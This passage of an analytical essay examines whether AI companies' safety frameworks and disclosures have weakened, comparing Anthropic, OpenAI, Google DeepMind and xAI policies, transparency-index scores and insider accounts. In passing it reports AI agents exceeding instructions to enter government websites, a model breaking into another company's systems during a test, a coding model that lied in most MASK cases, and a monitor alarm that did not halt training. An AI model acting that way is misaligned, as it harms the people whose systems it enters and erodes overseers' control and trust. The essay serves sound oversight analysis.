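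The two sides agree on more than their dispute suggests. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought that abandoning it was right, but wanted Anthropic held to account for having made it. Mowshowitz preferred an open retreat to a quiet change just before a release. The evidence supports the critics' claim that Anthropic let people believe in a firmer promise than it was prepared to keep. It also supports Williams and Freund's view that admitting this was better than the alternatives left by 2026. But the admission gives readers reason to discount the word "will" in version 3.0 as well, because a promise that a company can withdraw before it becomes hard to keep is close to what economists call cheap talk.

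The rewrite is therefore mixed by the usual measures. It is more candid about its limits but less specific about what the company must do if a model becomes very dangerous, which is where specificity mattered most. Part of that loss is smaller than it looks, because Anthropic had never properly defined ASL-4. The policy's introduction explains the change of approach, but the announcement never uses the word "pause". Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, was more direct in a separate post, calling the move away from an implied promise to pause the biggest change in the document.

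### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework as a beta in December 2023. Under it, OpenAI graded models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* summarizes the framework as limiting the release and development of models by grade. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and would stop developing one whose risk remained critical.

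OpenAI first revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, keeping only two levels, "high" and "critical", as Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported. Fortune (2025) contrasted OpenAI's new willingness to release high-risk models with its earlier limit of medium risk. The contrast overstates the change, because the old grades described the risk left after safeguards and the new ones describe the model's abilities. A model with dangerous knowledge and excellent safeguards could have counted as medium in 2023 but would now count as high. Under the revised *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may release such a model once the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

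OpenAI's disclosures became less informative when the framework lost its two lower grades. The GPT-4o card showed that persuasion had reached medium, but if a model now falls short of "high", the grade doesn't show whether it came close. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, which Mowshowitz criticized in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He thought society could not be expected to deal on its own with persuasion as powerful as the beta's critical level described.

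The remaining thresholds leave much to judgment. A model reaches the high level for biological and chemical weapons if it helps novices make them, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, notes that the framework doesn't specify whether that means 0.01 percent of novices or all of them. The post also calls the high level for hacking vague and says this threshold might miss a model that greatly helps human hackers without automating their work.

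OpenAI also added an exception in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which says that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall danger. It also promised to stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions are clearer than the ones in Anthropic's old loophole, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. A Safety Advisory Group of employees makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI disputes this and says that the team remains.

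Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has become somewhat more detailed over time. In the first version, published in May 2024, the company named "critical capability levels" in four areas, including hacking and biological weapons. It described possible safeguards without saying which level would require which, and aimed to have the framework working by early 2025. The second version, published in February 2025, recommended a level of security for each capability and called for a safety case, reviewed by an internal council, before release. In September 2025, Google added a level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework. Google also extended safety cases to some large-scale internal uses.

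Google had never promised as much as Anthropic, so it had fewer commitments to withdraw. In the February 2025 version of its framework, it presented its security measures as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others followed. Anthropic took a similar position a year later and received far more criticism for it. A company that hedges from the start will look more consistent across versions than one that promises a lot and then retreats, even if they end up with similar policies.

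### What the change logs record

Anthropic keeps a public log of revisions to its policy. It has published marked-up copies of versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 that show every altered word. It lists no such copy for version 3.0, the most important revision, although one would have been hard to use because that version was a complete rewrite. The log inside the policy describes version 3.0 in two sentences, one of which refers readers to the announcement.

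The log leaves out a change to which internal models Risk Reports must cover. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the reports to cover internal models that posed significantly more danger than the public ones in any of the policy's main risk areas, including weapons. Version 3.4, of July 2026, requires this only for risks from misaligned models and automated research. No log entry since February mentions the shorter list, though one refers to a refined approach to updates on individual models. The change may have a good reason, since a model that only employees can use is less likely to help a terrorist.

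Other entries describe changes more openly. In July, Anthropic recorded that it would no longer share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who have regular clearance. At least 200 employees would get them, and the others would get lightly redacted copies. Fewer employees can now notice if the public version leaves out something important. But in the same revision, Anthropic promised to disclose every redaction in the public version.

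OpenAI also listed its changes in April 2025, but Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, noticed that the list left one out. The beta had called for tests of versions of a model that OpenAI had fine-tuned, or trained further, to bring out dangerous abilities, and OpenAI had narrowed this requirement. An incomplete list can be worse than none, because readers who trust it have less reason to compare the documents themselves.

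### Whether the thresholds hold models back

Whether a framework works can depend on how strictly the company applies it, as well as on how precise it is. In August 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set a numerical limit on dishonesty in its framework but did not follow it. The limit was that a model should lie in fewer than half of the cases in MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. About a week later, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, and reported a rate of roughly 70 percent.

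xAI explained that the model was meant for programming and not for use as a general assistant. This is a reasonable argument about how much harm the lies would do, although a programmer also needs to know whether the model really fixed a bug. But the limit made no exception for coding models. xAI's rule was more specific than almost anything in its rivals' frameworks, and the company was candid enough to publish the score. It still released the model. The limit was also very lenient, since a model that lied 49 percent of the time would have passed.

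Anthropic's ASL-3 standard had more effect. To meet it for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the company turned on filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop these filters, and that requiring safeguards before launch made them a priority throughout the company. The filters restricted what the model would do for customers, but there is no public evidence of whether meeting the standard delayed the release, or for how long.

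The strongest case is OpenAI's Astra. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that the model had reached the critical level for hacking. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI tightened its security, began to monitor every use of Astra with tools, and paused any Astra work that didn't meet the new rules.

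The framework had left OpenAI badly prepared for this situation because it didn't specify safeguards for critical models, a gap Stein-Perlman had pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* after the 2025 revision. Under the framework, OpenAI was to halt development of such a model until it had specified the safeguards. OpenAI halted only part of the work. It kept its promise only if the controls it announced that day count as specifying those safeguards, and OpenAI itself decided whether they did.

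Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. It estimated that the new monitoring increased the computing needed for the work it covered by about 20 percent. Because these measures slowed development and used more computing, they are better evidence of concern than a statement would be. OpenAI also announced that it would revise the framework, having just met its highest threshold for the first time.

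Not all of this was due to the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) ties the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident, in which a different OpenAI model broke into another company's systems during a test. The threshold seems to have led to the extra controls on Astra and the limits on its most advanced hacking abilities, which OpenAI at first offered only to a small group of testers. OpenAI acknowledged that these limits would also block some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

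According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company restarted the large training run on August 28, confirmed on September 1 that Astra was critical, and released it on September 3. The release came 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release, but it had not published an earlier release date, so outsiders can't tell how much the threshold delayed Astra.

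Later that month OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, without citing a threshold. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the danger of unauthorized actions. The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without permission. The framework's thresholds cover biological and chemical weapons, hacking and self-improvement, but not whether a persistent model stays within its instructions. OpenAI may have applied a stricter standard than its framework required, but it hadn't published that standard, so nobody outside the company could check whether the next model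 met it.

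## Studies that score AI disclosures year by year

Reading individual documents shows how particular companies have changed, but finding out whether the industry as a whole discloses less than it used to requires asking many companies the same questions repeatedly. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have published three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. In 2025 they announced that transparency was declining. About two thirds of the drop they reported comes from a change in which companies they scored.

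### How the Transparency Index works

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot. For each company, the researchers take one flagship model and ask 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, about what the company has made public. Each yes earns a point, even if the results disclosed are poor. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators concern the resources used to build the model, such as training data, computing power and human labor. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its abilities, risks and safeguards, and 36 concern what happens once people use it.

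Two researchers score every indicator independently and then settle their disagreements. In 2025 they gave the same score 89 percent of the time. They send the scores to the companies, which can object or disclose more. The companies' replies that year raised scores by almost 10 points on average.

The first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in October 2023, found an average score of 37 out of 100. Seven months later, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reported that the average had risen to 58. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reported that it had fallen to about 41.

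| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest | Lowest | Who gathered the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | 12 | The researchers |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | 33 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | 14 | Seven of the companies; the researchers for the other six |

IBM's 95 is the highest score in the index's history. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored lowest, at 14 each. Because scores vary this widely, the average depends heavily on which companies the researchers include.

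### The same nine companies

Nine companies have scores for both 2024 and 2025.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| Average of the nine | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |

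The published average fell by 17.2 points, but the average for these nine companies fell by only 6.1. The rest of the drop came from changes in which developers the index covered. Five developers left after 2024, including the open project that had scored 85, and their average had been about 63. The four companies that joined in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5.

The 6.1 points also average very different changes. IBM and Writer, which both sell mainly to businesses, improved a lot, while the other seven companies' scores all fell, by about 15 points on average. Five of those seven, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Their scores fell by 11 points on average, and Meta accounts for about half of that. The 11-point figure is more relevant than one that includes IBM for a reader who mainly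 wants to know about frontier developers.

The trend also depends on the starting year. The six companies scored in all three editions averaged 36 in 2023, 54 in the second edition and 43 in 2025, so by that measure they were more open in 2025 than in 2023. Meta's and OpenAI's scores fell over that period. They ranked first and second among the six in 2023, with 54 and 48, and last and second to last in 2025.

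### Why the comparison still isn't clean

Following the same companies removes only one of the problems. In 2025 the researchers kept 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones. A company that disclosed the same information in both years could therefore have received a different score.

Many of the changes made points harder to earn. In 2024 a company got a point for clearly describing several things its model could do, and "text generation" might have counted as one. In 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. A company that claimed outsiders could reproduce its tests now had to publish the code and prompts. But the researchers made some questions easier. They asked for the five largest sources of each kind of training data instead of all of them, and gave credit to a company that said it lacked a piece of information and named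 the supplier that had it. The same disclosure would probably score lower in 2025, though it is hard to say by how much. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the researchers' summary for the public, mentions the new criteria, but only well after the headline.

The researchers also changed how they gathered information twice. In 2023 they searched for what the companies had already published. In 2024 they asked the companies to submit reports, and every company disclosed new information in its report. According to Bommasani and colleagues, this new information added 14.2 points to the average score, about two thirds of the rise since 2023. Much of the apparent improvement in 2024 therefore came from the reports the researchers requested, not from better system cards or technical reports.

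According to the website of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30 percent of the companies the researchers contacted in 2025 agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent. One company that declined said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. The researchers wrote the initial reports for six companies themselves, including Anthropic and Mistral, which had both submitted their own the year before.

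Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 in 2025, while the others averaged 25. Part of the gap reflects a real difference in disclosure. Wan and colleagues compared the companies on six items that anyone can check, such as whether a company publishes a change log or the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Companies that wrote reports earned 4.6 of the six points and the others 3.5. This gap is much smaller than the one in the full scores, which suggests that companies that don't submit a report lose points on matters they might have been willing to disclose.

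Of the nine returning companies, all but Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in both years. The average score of these seven fell by only 1.9 points, but that somewhat understates the typical fall, because five of them dropped while IBM and Writer pulled the average up. The median change was a fall of 6 points, the same as for all nine. Because the test had also become harder, this is weak evidence of a general decline.

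The models changed as well. In 2024 the researchers scored Mistral on Mistral 7B, whose weights anyone could download, and in 2025 on Medium 3, which customers can use only through the company. Mistral lost all 15 of its points for disclosing how it built its model. Some of its 37-point fall therefore reflects the change of model, and some may reflect the missing report.

### Items that companies stopped disclosing

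A better test is to check whether a company still discloses a specific item that it disclosed before. This avoids most of the problems with the totals, because the result doesn't depend on the other 99 questions.

AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, is the clearest case. In 2024 it reported that training its model had taken 6 × 10²³ computing operations and 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, and had caused 200 to 300 tonnes of carbon emissions. It gave none of these figures for its 2025 model, and wrote instead that its computing suppliers have "active sustainability and carbon offset programs". Replacing a number with a reassuring description is what drift should look like, but AI21 had first published the carbon figure during the 2024 exercise, so it withdrew a disclosure that the researchers had only recently obtained from it.

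OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but didn't name a provider in 2025. It also disclosed less about how it enforces its rules for users. In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI described how automated classifiers and human reviewers looked for misuse, and how it warned, suspended or banned repeat offenders. Wan and colleagues found the o3 system card much sparser about enforcement, and quoted a passage in which OpenAI says only that the model can refuse to generate an image if a prompt may break the rules.

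In a technical report, Meta listed the categories of harmful behavior it had considered for Llama 2. It published no technical report for Llama 4, and the researchers could not find a similar list elsewhere. Amazon had promised to notify customers of new model versions and give them time to switch. A year later, it said it did not publicly disclose its versioning protocol, though it labeled each model with its life-cycle stage.

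Other examples are less convincing. Meta said it trained Llama 2 on 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. For Llama 4 it gave the type of chip but not the number, which the researchers counted as a partial loss. But Meta also gave the total processing time, 7.38 million hours, which is more useful than a chip count for estimating how much computing the model needed. The researchers also counted Mistral's move from open to closed weights as a regression, but that was a decision about what to sell.

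Yes-or-no scoring can miss a loss of detail. AI21 once said it had used 768 Nvidia chips and 2,048 Google chips. In 2025 it said "about 1,500 processors", split roughly 60 to 40, and its score on the relevant indicator did not change.

The researchers offer all of these as examples, not a full count, so the examples show that companies have withdrawn information but not how often. There are also examples of progress. Google said that it did not publicly disclose the information for 30 of the 100 indicators, and Amazon did the same for 33. Google often gave a reason, for instance that rivals could use figures on computing power to work out its methods. Readers may not accept the reason, but they can tell that Google is withholding information it has. Eight of the 13 companies also described how they protect their models from theft, and some did so for the first time because the researchers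 asked.

Most of the withdrawn items concern data, hardware and energy, which the total score combines with safety disclosures. This helps explain how Anthropic and OpenAI could lose points while their system cards became more detailed about safety. In 2025 each company earned none of the nine points for computing power, but three of the five for risks and four of the five for safeguards. The index is therefore better evidence of growing commercial secrecy than of a decline in safety reporting. The main exceptions are OpenAI's thinner account of enforcement and Meta's missing risk categories.

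### Seven social-impact topics in 186 releases

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) covers fewer topics but many more models. The researchers collected what developers published when they released 186 models between 2018 and September 2025, including system cards, technical reports and blog posts. They looked for evaluations of seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

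Volunteers with a background in AI research scored each topic from 0 to 3:

- 0 if the developer did not mention an evaluation
- 1 for a vague mention, such as "We check for" bias
- 2 for a concrete result, such as a score on a named test, with little about the method
- 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation and put the result in context

For environmental and financial cost, a developer could also get a 1 for giving technical details that let readers estimate the figure. Most items had only one scorer, but two people independently scored a sample of 390. They agreed exactly on 85 percent and to within one point on 96 percent, which is good agreement for this kind of judgment.

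First-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party reports 2.64. The gap is large, but the comparison favors third parties because a developer that said nothing about privacy got a zero for privacy, while an academic paper about bias did not. The third-party average therefore reflects how thoroughly people write about a topic they have chosen to study. The first-party average seems to include reports that developers published after release, which were usually more detailed. The quarterly figures imply an average of about 0.56 for what developers published at release.

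Reuel and colleagues give averages for each quarter, along with the number of models. Combining these into years gives the following picture.

| Year | Models | All seven topics | Bias | Environmental cost | Sensitive content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 1.71 | 1.12 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.81 |

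The overall average halved in three years, and reporting on environmental impact fell much more. Reporting on sensitive content held up best, so companies probably didn't lose interest in all kinds of disclosure equally. Some interviewees said companies worry about offensive output because it can damage their reputation.

Averages over shorter periods are unreliable. In the second quarter of 2025 the average was 0.28, the lowest for any quarter with more than one model. In the third quarter it was 0.66, the highest since early 2024. A study ending in June would have reported a sharp drop, while one ending in September could have reported a recovery. The two quarters had 22 and 11 models, so a few releases by unusually open or secretive developers could account for much of the difference.

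Turnover also distorts the yearly averages, as it did the Transparency Index. Many developers entered the field after 2022, and several, including xAI and Tencent, scored zero on every topic. Comparisons within companies are therefore more informative. Meta reported its bias tests in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release. The researchers saw similar declines at Google and Anthropic. They also found that reporting on environmental impact had declined across developers' successive releases. Meta is a partial exception, since it still published an emissions estimate of 1,999 tonnes for Llama 4.

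The method could exaggerate the decline because the researchers scored the latest version of each document. Developers had had three years to add to a document from 2022, but only weeks or months to add to one from mid-2025. This difference is unlikely to explain a fall as large as the one in environmental reporting, because most developers don't keep revising the documentation of old models. It might explain part of the smaller changes.

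The study also barely covers the risks that take up most of a modern system card. The researchers left out joint evaluations with groups such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute because those deal with subjects such as biological weapons. Anthropic, whose system cards run to hundreds of pages, averaged 0.51 across the seven topics, less than DeepSeek. If a developer moved its staff from bias tests to weapons tests, the study would record only a decline. Readers who care about bias would still lose information that a long section on weapons doesn't replace.

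### Ratings of safety frameworks

Ratings of companies' safety policies deal more directly with catastrophic risks, which the Transparency Index and the social-impact study mostly leave out. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asks a panel of experts to grade companies in its AI Safety Index. Between the December 2024 and December 2025 editions, Anthropic's grade rose from C to C+, OpenAI's from D+ to C+, Google DeepMind's from D+ to C, xAI's from D− to D and Meta's from F to D.

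All five grades rose over roughly the same period in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI lost points on the Transparency Index. The two results are compatible because the institute's experts judge what companies do as well as what they publish. A company that starts to run better safety tests can earn a higher grade without becoming more open. A rise of half a grade may also mean little, because the institute revised its indicators and changed some of the panel between editions.

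SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates how well AI companies manage risk. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower in its July 2025 ratings than in October 2024, although Anthropic still came first with 35 percent. SaferAI attributed Anthropic's drop partly to the narrower security standard the company had openly adopted that May, so this part of the drop reflects a weaker commitment rather than a less candid document. SaferAI had also made its method more detailed between the two ratings, which accounted for some of the difference in scores.

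### Promotional language

The Transparency Index, the social-impact study and these ratings all check for missing information or weak practices. None measures how promotional a document is, so none can show directly whether safety disclosures are turning into marketing.

Some of the scoring rules could even conceal such a change. The Transparency Index gives no credit for AI21's sentence about carbon offset programs, but the 0–3 scale does give credit for a vague assurance. Suppose a developer that has never mentioned any of the seven topics adds one sentence on each, saying that it takes the matter seriously and checks for problems. Those sentences would tell readers almost nothing, but they could raise the developer's average from 0 to 1, which is higher than most developers achieve.

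A high-scoring disclosure can also be promotional. IBM, which scored 95 points, advertises its models by saying that business customers need "enterprise-grade trust". The companies it sells to want to know about training data and legal risks before they buy, so disclosure is useful marketing for IBM. This may be why companies that sell mainly to businesses took the top three places in 2025.

The closest thing to a measure of promotion is how much companies disclose on flattering subjects compared with unflattering ones. Twelve of the 13 companies in the 2025 index published tests of what their models can do, but only four published the results of risk tests when they released the model. Wan and colleagues suggest that capability results help sell a model, while risk results could expose the company to lawsuits. The imbalance fits selective disclosure well, but these figures cover a single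 year, and the rewritten indicators make it hard to tell whether the imbalance is growing.

A direct study would need readers to assess successive documents from the same companies without knowing their dates. The readers could mark every sentence that praises the product or the company without giving a checkable fact, and researchers could then compare the share of such sentences across versions. The researchers would also have to record which facts had disappeared, because otherwise a company that deleted both its failure rates and its slogans would seem to have become less promotional.

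## What people who write the disclosures say

Scores can show that companies stopped publishing something, but not why. Some of the people who run the tests, write the reports and draft the policies have offered explanations. They mostly describe reasons to leave things out, rather than pressure to add advertising.

### Ten anonymous interviews

Reuel and colleagues, who scored the social-impact reporting in 186 model releases, also interviewed ten people in September and October 2025. They described the interviewees as representatives of for-profit and non-profit developers, but their list has only five people at companies and two at non-profits. The others are a PhD student, a university researcher and an employee of a civil society organization. Seven of the ten worked in the United States.

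The researchers recruited people through their own professional contacts, and then through people those contacts suggested. The interviews were remote and lasted 45 to 90 minutes. The published quotes identify speakers only by type of employer, role and country. Anonymity probably made people franker, but readers can't tell whether an interviewee who says "we" works for a leading developer or a much smaller one.

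The questions also influenced the answers somewhat. Interviewers were instructed to show charts of the decline before asking why it was occurring, so the answers aren't independent evidence that it happened. The interview guide's question about barriers included time, legal risk, reputation and resources as examples. One of the researchers then picked quotes that gave context to the scores. The paper doesn't report how many interviewees shared each view.

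### Three reasons for a missing topic

Worry about reputation can lead a company to test more or publish less. The university researcher said companies focus on toxic output because it is already part of corporate risk management, while bias and unequal performance are less closely tied to reputation. A company employee who works on model design said offensive content gets "very intensive evaluation", especially at places like OpenAI and Anthropic.

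The same worry seems to keep companies from reporting their environmental impact. An employee of a company in Canada called it "a touchy subject" and said that companies that don't want to look bad "just don't report anything". The difference may be that anyone can provoke a chatbot into saying something offensive and post a screenshot, but nobody outside the company can measure the electricity used to train it.

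The model designer also said that bias was not a priority and, given the political climate, was "something we downplay". This is the closest any published quote comes to a first-hand description of drift, but it is one remark about one topic. It could mean that the company does less work on bias, publishes less about it, or both.

Several interviewees blamed a lack of good methods. The university researcher said that bias depends so heavily on context that no evaluations exist for it. An evaluator at a company in France called designing new frameworks "incredibly time consuming". Even energy use is hard to report, because power consumption varies with a data center's location and some computing providers won't disclose where theirs are.

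Poor methods are a better explanation for why companies have rarely covered some topics, such as the working conditions of data labelers, than for why they have dropped others. Reuel and colleagues point out that developers used to report their environmental impact, so reporting it was clearly possible. Bias is a less certain case. Meta published detailed bias tests for its early language models and could honestly have decided since then that those tests were poor, though a candid company would have told its readers so.

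The third explanation is that nobody had a reason to run the tests. The model designer said that evaluations often run only if they help product adoption, affect business metrics "or if regulation forces us". Another company employee mentioned legal compliance and the wish to reduce risk, so that a company can decide how much risk to accept. Wanting to reduce risk could justify running a test, but it gives the company no reason to publish the result. A topic can therefore disappear because nobody scheduled the test, without anyone deciding to hide it.

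A company that hides a bad result is less candid than one that never ran the test, so readers need to know which happened. The interview guide included a question that might have distinguished the two, about whether the company had run evaluations it didn't report and, if so, why. It also included a question about whether legal or public-relations concerns decided what was published. But both questions were in an optional part of the interview, and none of the quotes in the paper's findings answers them directly. None of the ten interviewees was listed as a lawyer or communications specialist, though such people would know most about what a company cuts from a draft.

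Vehicle developers had a chance to explain their reluctance much earlier, at a public meeting NHTSA held on October 20, 2017, about what made it difficult for companies to publish a VSSA. According to NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems* page, a panel questioned each speaker, and participants also discussed how the documents would be displayed and what NHTSA's role would be. The page has recordings but doesn't list the obstacles that companies named. NHTSA had invited companies to publish only the month before, and Waymo's first report came out that same October, so the difficulties can't have resulted from a later decline in the disclosures.

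### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson left OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 after three and a half years and explained why in an essay for *The Atlantic* on October 3. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He had also led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, the policy those reports applied.

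Robinson is not a programmer or a data scientist. In Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, the journalist Josh Marshall described Robinson's team as a link between the engineers who build the models and interested outsiders. Someone in that job sees how a report comes together but depends on technical staff for the results. If they never mentioned a test to him, he might have been as unaware as the public that the report left it out.

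Most of Robinson's essay is about how OpenAI works. The company releases a system, looks for problems and improves the safeguards, a practice it calls iterative deployment. Robinson wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026) and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. He thought the rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care. He wanted AI companies to run more like nuclear plants and busy airports, where other protections keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster, and he thought new rules alone would not be enough.

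He said less about the reports themselves. According to 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese account of the essay, he doubted whether existing safety tests can reveal what a model really intends. This criticism of the evidence would apply even if the writers reported every result honestly.

The same account describes a training run in which OpenAI's monitors raised an alarm but didn't shut the model down. Staff stopped the run two and a half hours later. OpenAI had presented wider monitoring as one of the main protections for GPT-6 Astra. A system card can describe a monitoring system correctly without including how long the company takes to act on an alarm.

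Robinson also saw a gap between OpenAI's words and its conduct, according to IT之家's *原OpenAI安全负责人戴维·罗宾逊“炮轰”老东家* (2026), a Chinese report that cites Business Insider. He noted that the company had repeatedly warned about the risks of more capable models. His complaint suggests that OpenAI was better at describing danger than at responding to it, not that its documents hid the danger.

None of this is a charge that managers softened the reports or removed bad results, and there is no such charge in The News International's summary of the essay. But Robinson's silence on the point is weak evidence that the reports were sound. He was responsible for them, so calling them misleading, unlike blaming the culture, would have meant criticizing his own work.

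People with inside knowledge may also have reasons to be careful. Shortly before the essay appeared, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, the company's chief futurist until July, objected that OpenAI should have explained what kind of information could justify such a serious step. Bot Mutiny found no reported connection between the dismissals and Robinson's departure, but an employee who read about the dismissals might have hesitated to tell an outsider what a draft system card contained.

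OpenAI replied to Robinson that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. The reply would be hard to disprove because it gives no number, date or method, and it doesn't address the launch schedule or the tests. OpenAI's recent conduct is a better answer. In September it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra and paused training of its most advanced models, which shows that it doesn't always put the next launch first.

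Some readers questioned Robinson's motives. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), another Chinese article, quotes online commenters who wanted anyone leaving an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose how much stock they held and how much they had sold. The request is reasonable, but the answer would be hard to interpret. An employee who has already sold can speak freely, while one who still holds shares loses money if the criticism does damage. Marshall found Robinson fairly credible because Robinson came from outside Silicon Valley and joined OpenAI as a skeptic about catastrophic risk, then changed his mind while working there. Marshall also suspected that Robinson had absorbed some of the company's assumptions during his three years there.

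### Holden Karnofsky on declaring a threshold crossed

Robinson's account concerns OpenAI's pace of work. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's framework, described a problem with the judgments that go into a disclosure. The old policy would have required demanding safeguards if Anthropic found that a model had reached the next danger level for weapons or automated AI research. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build them in time, so Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down. He thought this would badly hurt the company and bring little visible public benefit, so he felt great pressure to conclude that the models lacked the dangerous abilities and that the safeguards were on track.

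This could distort a disclosure without anyone lying. Suppose, using invented figures, that declaring a model dangerous would lead to a pause costing the company $10 billion, and that failing to declare a dangerous model would eventually cost it $20 billion in lawsuits and lost business. If the company considers only its own losses, it will declare the threshold crossed when it thinks the chance of danger is above 50 percent. If the pause cost only $1 billion, it would do so above 5 percent. With evidence that points to a 20 percent chance, the company would declare the threshold crossed in the second case but not in the first.

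The pressure matters most when the evidence is ambiguous, as Anthropic's evidence on biological weapons was. Karnofsky said he didn't think the company had made any unreasonable calls, but outsiders can't easily check this. He also had an interest in the argument, because his rewrite looks better if the old policy created bad incentives. But admitting to the pressure gives readers a reason to doubt his company's earlier findings, and he could have defended the rewrite without mentioning it, which makes the admission more believable.

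Anthropic's decision to turn on ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's critical rating for Astra show that companies can resist the pressure. But neither company faced the open-ended pause that Karnofsky had in mind.

Karnofsky's solution was that no conclusion in Anthropic's new Risk Reports would automatically force the company to stop, which he expects will make it easier for Anthropic to be honest. That should help, but a company that calls its own model dangerous can still alarm customers and attract regulators. The findings also mean less to readers when they don't force the company to act.

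He also described a vague standard that confused the people who had to meet it. Some Anthropic employees believed ASL-3 security had to stop even technically skilled colleagues with authorized access from stealing a model, while others thought the standard didn't cover theft by those colleagues. Karnofsky considered the first goal unrealistic in the time available and the second not very ambitious. An outsider who read that Anthropic had met the standard would have learned little without knowing which interpretation the company had used.

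Publishing a detailed report can still change how a company behaves. After Anthropic published its report on the ASL-3 safeguards, Karnofsky often heard colleagues who were considering changing the filters or exempting a customer point out that they would have to explain it in the next update. Preparing the report also forced the company to collect information from many teams and showed where its protections were weakest. Having to explain changes only influences decisions if the company expects to publish again. NHTSA knew of no developer that had updated its full VSSA, so probably few people at those companies worried about explaining changes in the next edition.

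## Longer records from finance, climate and safety engineering

AI companies have published safety documents for only a few years, and most vehicle developers published one and stopped. Companies have been filing annual reports, making climate pledges and writing formal safety arguments for much longer, and researchers have measured thousands of these documents. There is evidence of decline in all three fields, but only the climate pledges look much like marketing.

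### Vague climate pledges

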